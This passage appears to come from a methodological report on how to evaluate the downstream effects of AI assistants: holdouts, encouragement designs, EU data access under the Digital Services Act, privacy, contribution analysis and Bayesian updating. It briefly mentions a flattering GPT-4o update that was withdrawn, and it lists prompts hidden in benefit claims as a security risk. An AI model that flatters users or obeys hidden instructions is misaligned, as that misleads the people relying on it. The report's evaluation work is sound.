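A developer can preserve a comparison by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old product for a long time. If a developer with a million users launches a memory feature and withholds it from 1% of them for a year, the 10,000 people in the holdout are enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations in anything the logs record. To measure loneliness, the developer would need a survey. If 5% of each group answered, the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 0.13 standard deviations, and the people who answered might not be typical.

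Holdouts work better for new features than for whole assistants, because people denied an assistant can use a competitor's instead. Even people denied only a feature may switch to a product that has it. The developer also has to maintain two versions, and outside researchers usually cannot set up a holdout themselves.

Delayed access is easier for an employer. The UK government's guidance suggests randomising who gets a system early, which fits a gradual rollout. The benefits office could give half its teams the assistant in January and the rest in April, but it would then have no unassisted group after April. If caseworkers take six months to stop checking drafts, the office will see only the early fall in errors. After April, it can compare only longer use with shorter use, because the teams started three months apart.

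Researchers can also pay people to stop using an assistant, as Zhao and colleagues did. They gave their control group a one-day break instead of none, partly so that both groups would have similar expectations and similar reasons to drop out. Still, 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey but only 66% of the one-day group did, so the gap in loneliness in that survey may partly reflect who replied.

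Paying participants more would attract users who depend more on AI, but it could be very expensive. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone earning $6,000 a month, that is $1,740, about ten times the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid. METR considers the figure weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and it had to guess respondents' salaries. It suggests repeating the question and actually taking away some respondents' access. Researchers could also offer people different amounts at random. If stopping has a larger effect in the groups offered more, studies that pay little probably miss the people AI affects most.

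### Fixing the task or the model

When researchers assign fixed tasks, participants cannot withhold the ones they would hate to do without AI. METR's November pilot used fixed tasks, an option METR had listed after its second trial. Fixed tasks also make it easier to compare results from different years. But a task that someone new to a project can finish in eight hours may have little in common with a developer's work on a familiar project, which is why the first trial used real tasks.

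METR's other options include running shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning AI by developer gives participants less reason to withhold particular tasks, but they have more reason to refuse the trial because they might lose AI altogether. This design also needs more developers, because they no longer serve as their own controls.

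Researchers can also keep the model the same. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, so another team can keep a copy and repeat their trial years later. A company would have to agree to preserve a commercial model. If the model stays fixed during a long trial, participants will be using an increasingly outdated assistant, and some would turn to better ones. An archived model also lacks the product's filters, search tools and memory, unless somebody archives those too.

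### Encouraging use instead of withholding access

If everybody already has an assistant, researchers can randomise a nudge to use it, such as a reminder or a training session. This encouragement design leaves everyone free to choose. The effect of use is then:

effect of use = (average outcome with the nudge − average outcome without it) / (share using the assistant with the nudge − share using it without it)

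Suppose the benefits office sends reminders to a random half of its caseworkers. In that half, 80% use the assistant and the average score on a later unassisted test is 69.5. In the other half, 70% use it and the average is 70. Dividing the difference in scores (−0.5) by the difference in use (0.10) gives −5, so using the assistant lowers the score by 5 points.

That figure applies only to the 10% of staff who use the assistant because of the reminder. About 70% would use it with or without a reminder and 20% would not use it either way, so their average scores are the same in both halves and cancel out in the comparison. The 10% may be occasional users, and the study provides no information about the 70%, who include the heaviest users and so the people who could have lost the most skill.

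The dilution also means the study needs a much larger sample. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations among those who respond to the nudge becomes a difference of 0.02 between the halves. By the 16/*d*² rule, the office would need about 40,000 people per group, 100 times as many as in a trial with full compliance. With a stronger nudge that raised use from 50% to 80%, it would need only about 11 times as many as in the full-compliance trial.

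The formula assumes that the reminder affects scores only through use of the assistant, and that it doesn't discourage anyone from using the assistant. Small violations matter because the calculation divides by 0.10. If a training session also teaches some benefit rules and raises everyone's score by 0.2 points, the estimated effect changes from −5 to −3.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operations, gave some staff an assistant whose suggestions they could follow or ignore. It therefore estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of using the suggestions. Staff fully adopted suggestions in a growing share of chats as the experiment went on, so an estimate of the effect per user may depend on when researchers measure use.

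### Withholding help and exposing people to harm

The UK government advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee, especially if they plan to withhold a system from some people. Allocating access by lottery is easiest to defend when an office can't afford licences for everyone, or when nobody knows whether the assistant does more good than harm. It is harder to justify taking an assistant away from a claimant with dyslexia who depends on it to fill in forms. Researchers can exempt such people, but the trial will then provide no evidence about them.

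A developer can run a holdout without telling the users in it, which keeps their expectations from influencing the results but gives them no chance to consent or refuse. Releasing a feature to everyone at once denies nobody its benefits, but if the feature is harmful, the release exposes every user and leaves no comparison group that could reveal the harm.

When researchers suspect that a feature causes serious harm, they can randomise its removal. It would be wrong to give isolated teenagers a flattering AI companion for a year to see whether they got worse, but researchers could switch off the flattery for a random half of the adults who already use one. Nobody would face a greater risk than before. This design measures the effect of removing the flattery, which may be smaller than the effect of introducing it if some of the damage lasts.

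Such a trial needs a rule for stopping early, because leaving half the users with the old version becomes hard to justify as evidence of harm builds up. If researchers check the results five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings that chance back to 5%. Stopping early protects the participants but also ends the comparison, so researchers who stop a trial in its third month cannot measure harm or recovery in the twelfth.

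## Who holds the data and how outside researchers can get it

A developer can run a holdout because it controls the product and keeps the records. Outside researchers have to get records from others, usually more than one organisation. To estimate a downstream effect, they need to know who used an assistant and when, which version each person used, and what happened to those people later. Providers, the companies that run the assistants, hold the records of use and versions, while schools, employers, health systems and statistics offices hold most of the records of what happened later.

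Researchers also need to join these records person by person. Suppose a provider reports that 40% of a school's pupils use its assistant, and the school reports that its average mark fell by 2 points. Those two figures would be the same if users lost 5 points each and the other pupils none, if every pupil lost 2 points because the exam was harder, or if users lost nothing and the others lost 3.3 points each.

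Existing studies tend to have good records of either chatbot use or later outcomes, but not both. The Danish study of chatbots and pay had official earnings records, but it relied on workers to say whether they used chatbots. The disempowerment study had conversation logs but no records of what users did afterwards. Even a dataset that links use to outcomes can mislead if people are matched to the wrong records. If researchers wrongly match a fifth of pupils to somebody else's marks, a true gap of 5 points between users and non-users will look like a gap of about 4.

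### What companies and agencies monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The last two columns of the table apply these categories to the hypothetical benefits office.

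| Category | What it checks | Possible measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of drafts that are wrong | The office |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Hours of downtime | The provider |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of drafts that staff sign without opening the evidence | The office |
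| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Claims with hidden instructions to the assistant | The provider and the office |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Share of letters that explain the right to appeal | The office |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Share of claimants behind with rent | Landlords and claimants |

Even the companies involved often have only some of the data. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business that deploys it tells it. An employer may not know which assistants its staff use on personal accounts. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing the logs.

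Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies gain little by reporting incidents. Customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and competition encourages quick releases. One participant complained that even studies exempt from the rules on human subjects can take months to get approval. These anonymous comments come from workshop notes, so they indicate which obstacles practitioners notice but not how common each one is.

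Large-scale impacts are the category closest to downstream effects. Rao and colleagues found no settled way to measure benefits to people. Incident reports also suit this category poorly, because a harm may be spread thinly over thousands of people and be impossible to observe in any one of them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central organisation able to monitor their use. The report itself covers only AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, so it leaves out social indicators and broader economic trends, which evaluators would need for much of the table's last row.

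### Routes to the data

Researchers outside a company have six main routes, and each omits something different.

| Route | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregates that a provider publishes | Use by millions of people, by subject and date | Individual histories, later outcomes and anything the provider did not count |
| A joint study with a provider | Detailed use, joined to surveys or a trial | Questions the provider declined and results it withheld |
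| Public collections of chats | Full conversations that anyone can reanalyse | Usually, who the users were and what happened to them |
| Chats that users donate | Long personal histories, joined to other records if donors agree | People who refuse, and chats that donors have deleted |
| Third-party traffic estimates | Approximate visits to competing services | Individual users, conversations and some sudden changes |
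| Access that the law compels | Internal records, including those of people who would never volunteer | Services and subjects outside the law |

Published aggregates protect privacy by reporting totals instead of individual records. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, summarises patterns across conversations with Claude. Its developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, describe a trade-off between privacy and "granularity", and acknowledge that they cannot directly observe the full effects on society from chat data.

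Monthly totals don't show how individual users change. Suppose a provider reports that 10% of its 1,000 users had emotional conversations in each of January, February and March. The same 100 people may have confided in the assistant every month, which could indicate growing dependence, or 300 different people may have done so once, which could reflect a passing need. The provider could distinguish these cases without naming anyone by publishing how many users had such conversations in one, two or all three months. Data on rare harms is harder to publish safely. If a provider reports only on groups of at least 1,000 users, a harm that affects 400 people won't appear.

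Public collections such as WildChat, a large set of conversations gathered from deployed chatbots, let other teams check a finding against the original text. But people may write differently when they know their chats will become public. Any sensitive material that a collection's makers fail to remove also stays in it. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, software for detecting personal information mostly misses the sensitive content in sexually explicit stories that users write with chatbots.

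Researchers can survey people who donate their own chat histories, as the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* did, and ask permission to look up their exam results, which they could not do with an anonymous public collection. The main weakness is that donors may not represent all users. People with the most worrying chats may be the least willing to share them. Suppose 10% of users confide in an assistant, and 15% of them agree to donate their chats, compared with 30% of everyone else. Only about 5% of the donors will be people who confide, so the study will understate how common confiding is by about half.

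### Traffic estimates that miss known outages

Companies such as Similarweb and Semrush estimate how many people visit a website. Researchers could use these estimates to study a ban or an outage without asking the provider for data. In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) checked whether the estimates reflect known events. They plotted Similarweb's daily figures for clicks from Google and Bing to 7,791 popular websites in May 2024. Google had an outage on 1 May and Bing had one lasting several hours on 23 May, but neither was clearly visible in the figures.

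This is a modest test because a one-hour outage would remove only about 4% of a day's clicks if searches were spread evenly, and some people would search again later. The longer Bing outage is a stronger test, but two events are too few to show how often the estimates fail.

The stronger part of the paper is its explanation of how such failures would bias a study. Similarweb and Semrush do not count every visit. They feed partial data from user panels and other sources into a model, which may smooth out sudden changes. If the model gives a weight *λ* to a smoothed version of a site's past traffic, then:

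reported effect = (1 − *λ*) × true effect + *λ* × effect in the smoothed series

Suppose a ban cuts visits to an assistant by 40% overnight and *λ* is 0.5. The smoothed series has not yet moved, so the reported fall is only 20% at first. The reported fall approaches 40% over the following weeks, so an immediate response looks gradual.

The model may also borrow information from similar sites. If assistant A goes down, its visits might fall by 60% while visits to its competitor B rise by 10%. If 30% of the estimate for B comes from the change at A, B's reported change will be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × (−60%) = −11%. A researcher would conclude that users of A had not switched to B, even though they had.

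An event can also change how well the panel represents all users. During a ban, for instance, people may use tools that make them appear to be in another country. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that researchers usually see neither the raw data nor the model, so they cannot tell the size or direction of the bias. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recommend using these estimates for description and benchmarking, but not for measuring causal effects. Counts of website visits also leave out use through a phone app.

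### Who decides what gets published

In a joint study, the provider can supply exact usage records and assign people to different versions of the assistant, as in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. But it may also choose the partners and questions, and control what the partners publish. Because of Anthropic's redactions, for example, readers of METR's November 2026 assessment have to trust METR's judgement of key evidence they cannot see.

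A provider may have good reasons to redact a study, such as security or users' privacy, but its decisions could also depend on the results. Suppose an assistant lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, and each study of it has a standard error of 0.1. By chance, about 16% of studies will find no harm or a small benefit. If the provider allows only those studies to be published, the published average will be a benefit of about 0.05, even though each study was sound. Researchers can protect themselves by registering the study publicly and agreeing on their right to publish before anyone sees a result. The provider might keep the right to remove trade secrets or personal data, with an independent person checking that it removes nothing else.

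### The European route, step by step

In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to get some data without the provider's agreement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of access under Article 40. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts on a social network, and "vetted" researchers can get internal data through a regulator. Most conversations with an assistant are private, so public data probably offer little for studying downstream effects.

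The rules for the second kind are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers apply through an online portal. They prove that they belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and declare that they have no relevant commercial interests. They explain why they need each type of data, for what period, and how they will protect it. They also promise to make their results available free of charge.
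2. The regulator in the country where the company is based has 80 working days to approve or reject the application, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the terms and the dates on which access begins and ends.
3. The company can ask for changes if it cannot access the data itself or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial interests may justify stricter security but are not automatic grounds for refusal.
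4. If the company disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline. Arranging mediation can take 25 working days and the mediation itself another 40. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can go to court.
5. The company sends the researchers the data or lets them work in a secure computing environment. It also provides documentation such as codebooks and records of changes.

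The decision and a full mediation could take a total of 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the company's request for changes. A court case would add more time. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, notes that a company based in Ireland may have to challenge a reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and their application was rejected on 19 February for failing five of seven criteria. One was proof that they qualified as researchers. They worked full time at universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch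 regulator, but it could give only a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law. They now advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

Researchers withdrew six of the eight applications for data access that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes an official who said that nobody had yet obtained data.

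It is unclear whether anyone has yet obtained data through vetted access. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after reading its AI-written search summaries. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, September 2026) says AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this research, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only the request.

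### What the designation of ChatGPT covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", after OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the company has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will help supervise ChatGPT. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary updated on 18 October, still listed ChatGPT as designated. If researchers applied for data in the first week of January and the regulator used its full 80 working days, they would have a decision in late April at the earliest.

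The delegated regulation gives examples of data that vetted researchers may request, several of which would help evaluators of assistants. Individual histories of what people saw and did could reveal gradual changes in use. Results of A/B tests could show what a company knew before it released an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Records of changes could help researchers date a new version. The regulation also anticipates that researchers will combine a company's data with data from elsewhere, and it bars companies from restricting the analytical tools researchers use. But it doesn't require schools or hospitals to supply data on outcomes.

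The largest open question is whether the law covers ordinary chat. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a conference talk, that the law has no category for very large AI services. If only search is covered, researchers could study which news sources ChatGPT cites before an election, but perhaps not whether talking to it every night makes people lonelier.

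Vermeulen and Lemoine see arguments on both sides of whether researchers can request ChatGPT's chat data. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to the designated service, and chat may qualify as one. The Commission's list of risks gives this reading some support, because it includes effects on mental well-being, which would be hard to assess from web searches alone. The question will probably remain open until a regulator decides a request for chat data or a court rules on one.

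Even if the law covers chat, companies may dispute what counts as "data", which the law does not define. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. Such figures would have the same gaps as the totals that providers already publish. The delegated regulation refers to individual histories, which supports a broader reading, but its examples come mostly from social media and shopping and do not include conversations with an assistant.

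The law also restricts vetted researchers to studying systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them. A study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers' mental health would fit more easily than a study of whether it helps immigrants write to their landlords, so evaluators who want to count unintended benefits may need donated data or a joint study as well. Access to OpenAI's records would also not give researchers a comparison group of people who use no assistant.

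### Privacy and lasting consent

Removing names does not make chats anonymous. Suppose a user in a town of 50,000 mentions that she teaches at a secondary school and has a particular illness. If one resident in 500 has that job and one in 100 has that illness, about one person is likely to fit both. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that an outsider might identify an AI agent's user from the times and details of the agent's activities. Chats also contain facts about people who never agreed to share them, such as a husband whose wife asks an assistant about his drinking.

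Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping conversation text separate from outcome data. In a study of pupils, for example, each pupil could receive a random code. The provider would attach weekly minutes of use, model versions and broad topics to the code, and the school would attach exam marks. An independent data centre would join the two files, and researchers would analyse them there without seeing names or conversations. They would have to trust the provider's topic labels, so the centre should check a sample against the original chats. In a small study, a combination of marks and dates could still identify a pupil.

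People who donate their chats agree to share them. Vetted researchers in the EU can rely on legal grounds other than consent, such as the public interest, so their data can include people who would have refused. This avoids much of the selection bias in donated data, but it exposes people who confided in an assistant without expecting a researcher to study what they wrote. That exposure is a good reason to give researchers labels or totals instead of the chats themselves when those are enough to answer the question.

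Slow effects make consent harder still. The signs of harm in the Cambridge-Somerville study emerged about thirty years after the programme ended. A pupil who agrees to a one-year study of homework has not agreed to let researchers compare her chats with her hospital records at 40. Researchers who may want to follow up should ask at the start for permission to contact participants again and to use specific records up to a stated date. They should ask again when child participants become adults. Participants must also be free to leave, and if 1% of those remaining withdraw each month, about 55% will be left after five years.

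A reasoned request under the DSA has an end date, and a provider may delete old logs or close, so the records may no longer exist by the time researchers have permission to join them. Researchers planning a ten-year study should therefore collect usage records every month, and agree in advance who will store them and when to destroy them.

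## Judging whether the assistant was a cause

Evaluators may get all the records they ask for and still have no single study that establishes what caused a change. Suppose the benefits office makes more wrong decisions in the year after it adopts the assistant. The rules also changed that year, and two experienced caseworkers left. The evaluators have no similar office to compare it with, and the only relevant trial tested a different assistant. They still have to tell the office whether the assistant contributed to the increase.

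Contribution analysis is a method for judging whether the assistant was a cause. John Mayne set it out in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide from the Institutional Learning and Change Initiative. He infers that a programme contributed to a change if its theory of change is plausible, staff carried out the programme, the expected chain of results occurred, and evaluators have taken account of other influences.

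Claiming that the assistant contributed to an effect is weaker than claiming that it was solely responsible. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, describe a "contributory cause" as an essential part of a combination that produces the change. At the benefits office, caseworkers might skip the evidence only because the assistant has drafted a decision and their time target doesn't allow them to check it. The assistant and the target would then both be contributory causes of the extra errors.

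### Six steps and a government chatbot

Mayne divides the work into six steps:

1. Evaluators state the question and how sure they need to be. They also consider whether a programme of that size could plausibly have made a difference.
2. They set out the theory of change, its assumptions and the other factors that could explain the result.
3. They gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and those other factors.
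4. They assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak links, where the evidence is thin or people disagree.
5. They collect new evidence on the weak links.
6. They revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

The UK government's guidance applies the method to an invented case. A department replaces an old chatbot, which suggested links by matching words, with one built on a language model. The evaluators ask whether the new chatbot made users more satisfied and reduced calls to the call centre. They suggest three ways it could have done so: its answers are more accurate and relevant, it shows only the information a user needs, and its human-like conversation keeps people engaged. They also list rival explanations: the department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier, and users' attitudes to AI or to the services themselves could affect the results.

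Satisfaction improved slightly after the website overhaul and improved more after the chatbot launched. Calls also fell after the launch. The average user used the chatbot more often, and a survey found few people opposed to AI in public services. The evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed to both the higher satisfaction and the fall in calls, and that the other changes to the website are unlikely to explain them fully.

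The evaluators do not discuss a weakness in that explanation. The department had not updated the old chatbot with the new information on the website, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than from the language model. Updating the old chatbot might have achieved that part more cheaply. The overhaul's effect could also have been delayed, since the UK government notes that early problems may keep satisfaction low at first. The evidence for the third mechanism is especially weak, because almost as many users preferred written guidance as preferred conversation, and nobody tested a version that sounded less human.

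Fewer calls could even be a sign of harm, because a user who gets a convincing but wrong answer has no reason to phone. The case includes separate tests of the chatbot's accuracy, which would show how often it gives wrong answers but not what happens to the people who act on them. To find out, the department could check whether chatbot users made more mistakes on their forms.

Evaluators can sometimes stop early in the causal chain. Mayne notes that after a vaccination campaign, they can infer immunity from the number of vaccinations because earlier programmes established that link. Few links between AI assistants and later outcomes have comparable evidence, so evaluators usually have to follow the chain further.

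### How much a piece of evidence should count

In *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016) argue that methods of this kind give evaluators too little guidance on how strongly their data support a claim. With process tracing, which political scientists developed to explain single events, evaluators judge this by asking how likely they would be to find a piece of evidence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

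*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) illustrates the main tests with the claim that one organisation's report influenced another's strategy. The first two columns of figures in the table are Befani's estimates. The last two show how confident an evaluator who started out 50% confident would be after looking for the evidence.

| Evidence | Expected if the claim is true | Expected if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
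|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two organisations' documents broadly agree ("hoop test") | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| They share long identical passages ("smoking gun") | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| The second organisation had seen confidential drafts ("straw in the wind") | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a claim, but passing one adds little support. A smoking gun strongly supports a claim, while its absence weakens the claim only to a limited extent. A straw in the wind is supposed to be weak evidence either way, but here it changes the evaluator's estimate a lot, so the probabilities are a better guide than the labels.

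For the government chatbot, a hoop test would be whether calls about the subjects it can answer decreased. A smoking gun would be a jump in calls whenever the chatbot failed but the rest of the website kept working. If the chatbot never failed, that evidence is unavailable, whereas level call numbers during a failure would be contrary evidence. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for evaluators, says that unavailable evidence limits how confident they can be in a claim, while contrary evidence counts against the claim itself.

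Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating confidence. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose the evaluators at the benefits office start with a probability of 0.3 that the assistant contributed to the rise in errors (all numbers here are invented). They then find that most of the missed errors were plainly visible in the claimants' documents. They judge that this finding had a probability of 0.6 if the assistant contributed and 0.2 if it did not. Because the finding is three times as likely if the assistant contributed, the odds triple from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 1.29. The new probability is 1.29/2.29, or about 0.56. If most of the missed errors had not been plainly visible, the probability would have fallen to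 about 0.18.

The result depends on the guesses behind it. If the starting probability is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the evidence is two to four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73. Befani suggests working with such ranges when evaluators are uncomfortable with exact figures. She also warns that people tend to underestimate how likely the evidence would be if their preferred theory were false. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* points out that the method cannot estimate a net effect, so even a high probability would not show how many errors the assistant caused.

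### Studies that share a flaw

If the evaluators found three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.92. But suppose the evidence is three surveys in which staff judge their own carefulness. A newspaper story about careless caseworkers could make staff doubt themselves and so produce the same result in all three. In the extreme case, where one misleading survey guarantees that the others will mislead too, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.56, where the first survey put it.

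Befani and Mayne accept that more observations can strengthen a case, but only if they are independent. Studies with different authors, countries or samples are not necessarily independent. Many of the experiments on skill, for example, tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. Together they give good evidence of an immediate drop in performance, but another would hardly help show that the loss lasts. A year-long study with a weaker comparison group might add more, because a different flaw would have to produce the same result for the conclusion to be wrong.

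### Carrying a finding to the next model

The provider may have replaced the model by the time evaluators reach a judgement. The UK government advises evaluators to name the model they studied, describe how people used it, and evaluate again after a significant change. Repeating the whole evaluation for each update would be impractical, so they need to decide which parts of the old finding still apply.

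A mechanism may persist while the size of its effect changes. In the earlier example from the benefits office, 2% of decisions were wrong before the assistant was introduced, and 3% were wrong after caseworkers became less vigilant. Suppose a new model gets 1% of drafts wrong instead of 4%. Caseworkers trust it more and catch only a tenth of its errors instead of a quarter, so 0.9% of decisions are wrong. Vigilance has declined further, but the assistant now prevents more errors than it causes.

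In METR's trials with software developers, the effect of AI tools probably changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Developers' mistaken beliefs about their own speed may have outlasted the slowdown, because those beliefs depend on people's judgement as well as on the tools, but METR could not establish from its second trial whether they had.

Evaluators can therefore ask what each link in the theory of change depends on. A model's error rate or tendency to flatter can change suddenly, so they should measure it again after every major update. People's tendency to forget unused skills doesn't depend on the model, so earlier evidence for it should hold for longer. The office sets the time targets, which may stay the same through several models.

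The old evidence should also count for less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the finding from the benefits office carries over to a new model, and that otherwise it is irrelevant. The evaluators' confidence that the new model contributes to errors should then be halfway between 0.30 and 0.56, or 0.43.

### Why unwanted findings go unreported

Evaluators also have to consider which findings never reached them. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers contacted 44 senior officials to recruit the 14 policymakers and evaluators for the workshop mentioned earlier. Many declined, withdrew or never answered, and those with the most awkward experiences may have been among them. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, and the researchers worked from notes, not full transcripts. The workshop can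 therefore suggest explanations but cannot show how common each problem is.

Most participants said that evaluations usually ignore unintended effects. According to *Evaluating unintended consequences*, looking for them can make a government seem unsure of its own policy. Evaluators may also have to justify measuring a possible harm, which they don't have to do when they measure the official goals. Most areas of policy also have no system like the one drug regulators use to collect reports of side effects.

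When an evaluation finds harm, policymakers may react with denial, grief or anger. Participants described significant pressure to ignore inconvenient findings and even to create data. Independent evaluators may play down bad news to keep good relations with a client who could fund their next project. Ministers sometimes change a policy because of such findings but avoid saying so, because they fear critics will accuse them of a U-turn.

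Participants also thought that policymakers demand stronger proof of harms than of benefits. Suppose a department accepts a benefit once it is 60% likely but acts on a harm only at 95%. The three independent pieces of evidence in the earlier example raised the probability from 30% to 92%, which would be enough to accept the benefit but not to act on the harm.

Whether a programme appears to work can depend on which outcome evaluators choose to measure, before anyone collects data. Scared Straight, an American programme, took young people into prisons to deter them from crime. Its supporters preferred an evaluation that found the young people were more aware of prison straight after the visit. Participants in the workshop, however, cited the programme as one that had the opposite of its intended effect. Sure Start, a British programme for young children, looked like a success or a failure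 depending on whether evaluators measured social participation or educational attainment.

AI providers have some of the same incentives. Evidence of harm could drive away customers or help somebody sue them. A provider can fix a harmful model with an unannounced update, which protects users but leaves outsiders no record of the problem. But providers do sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI explained why it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, although users had already noticed the flattery, and Anthropic staff helped publish the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude.

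A provider's silence is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred. Suppose a provider would publish evidence of a harm 20% of the time if the harm existed, and 2% of the time, by mistake, if it did not. An evaluator who starts with a 0.3 probability of harm would raise it to 0.81 if the provider published, but lower it only to 0.26 if the provider stayed silent. Befani and Mayne similarly argue that praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence of success, because they will probably praise it whether or not it worked.

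### The Copilot pilot at the Department for Business and Trade

Organisations that buy assistants may also prefer favourable findings, particularly if they have already announced the purchase. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by an internal team at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, provides a partial test of this. From October to December 2024, the department gave licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, to 1,000 staff. About 70% of them were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random.

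The team collected usage data from Microsoft, interviewed staff, and asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week. They received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and 82% of those diaries came from volunteers. In the diaries, 72% of staff said they were satisfied with Copilot, and staff estimated that it saved them an average of 1.3 hours when drafting a document. The team sensibly counted time as lost if people discarded the output or did a task only because they had Copilot. For generating images, this changed an apparent saving of 1.5 hours per task into a loss of half an hour.

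The team also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A colleague who didn't know which people had used Copilot scored the results.

| Task | Average saving in diaries | Observed time, with and without Copilot (min:sec) | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 0.6 hours | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
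| Summarising | 0.8 hours | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |

The observed sessions had only two or three people in each group, too few to confirm or refute the diaries. The department concludes that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and takes this to suggest that bias in the diaries was small. But the two sources gave opposite results for data analysis, and their results for presentations also differed.

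The evaluation did not cover several effects. The team had no data from before the pilot and could not assess long-term effects. Value for money and environmental costs were studied separately. Some interviewees worried that relying on AI could limit people's development, but nobody tested their skills. The diary included a question about whether Copilot had changed how much people socialised with colleagues, but the report gives no results for it.

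The team recorded some benefits beyond saved time. A user with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings, and one whose first language was not English became more ambitious about their career. According to the report, neurodiverse staff were also significantly more satisfied than others. That finding is less certain because it was one of 14 comparisons involving health conditions and disabilities. At the 10% significance level the team used, we would expect one or two of these to be significant by chance.

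The department had most of what it needed for a randomised trial. It had given licences to about 300 people by lottery, and could have sent the same questions about workload, job satisfaction and contact with colleagues to another random sample of people who had neither volunteered nor received a licence. It would also have needed a higher response rate, since only about a fifth of the lottery group returned a usable diary.

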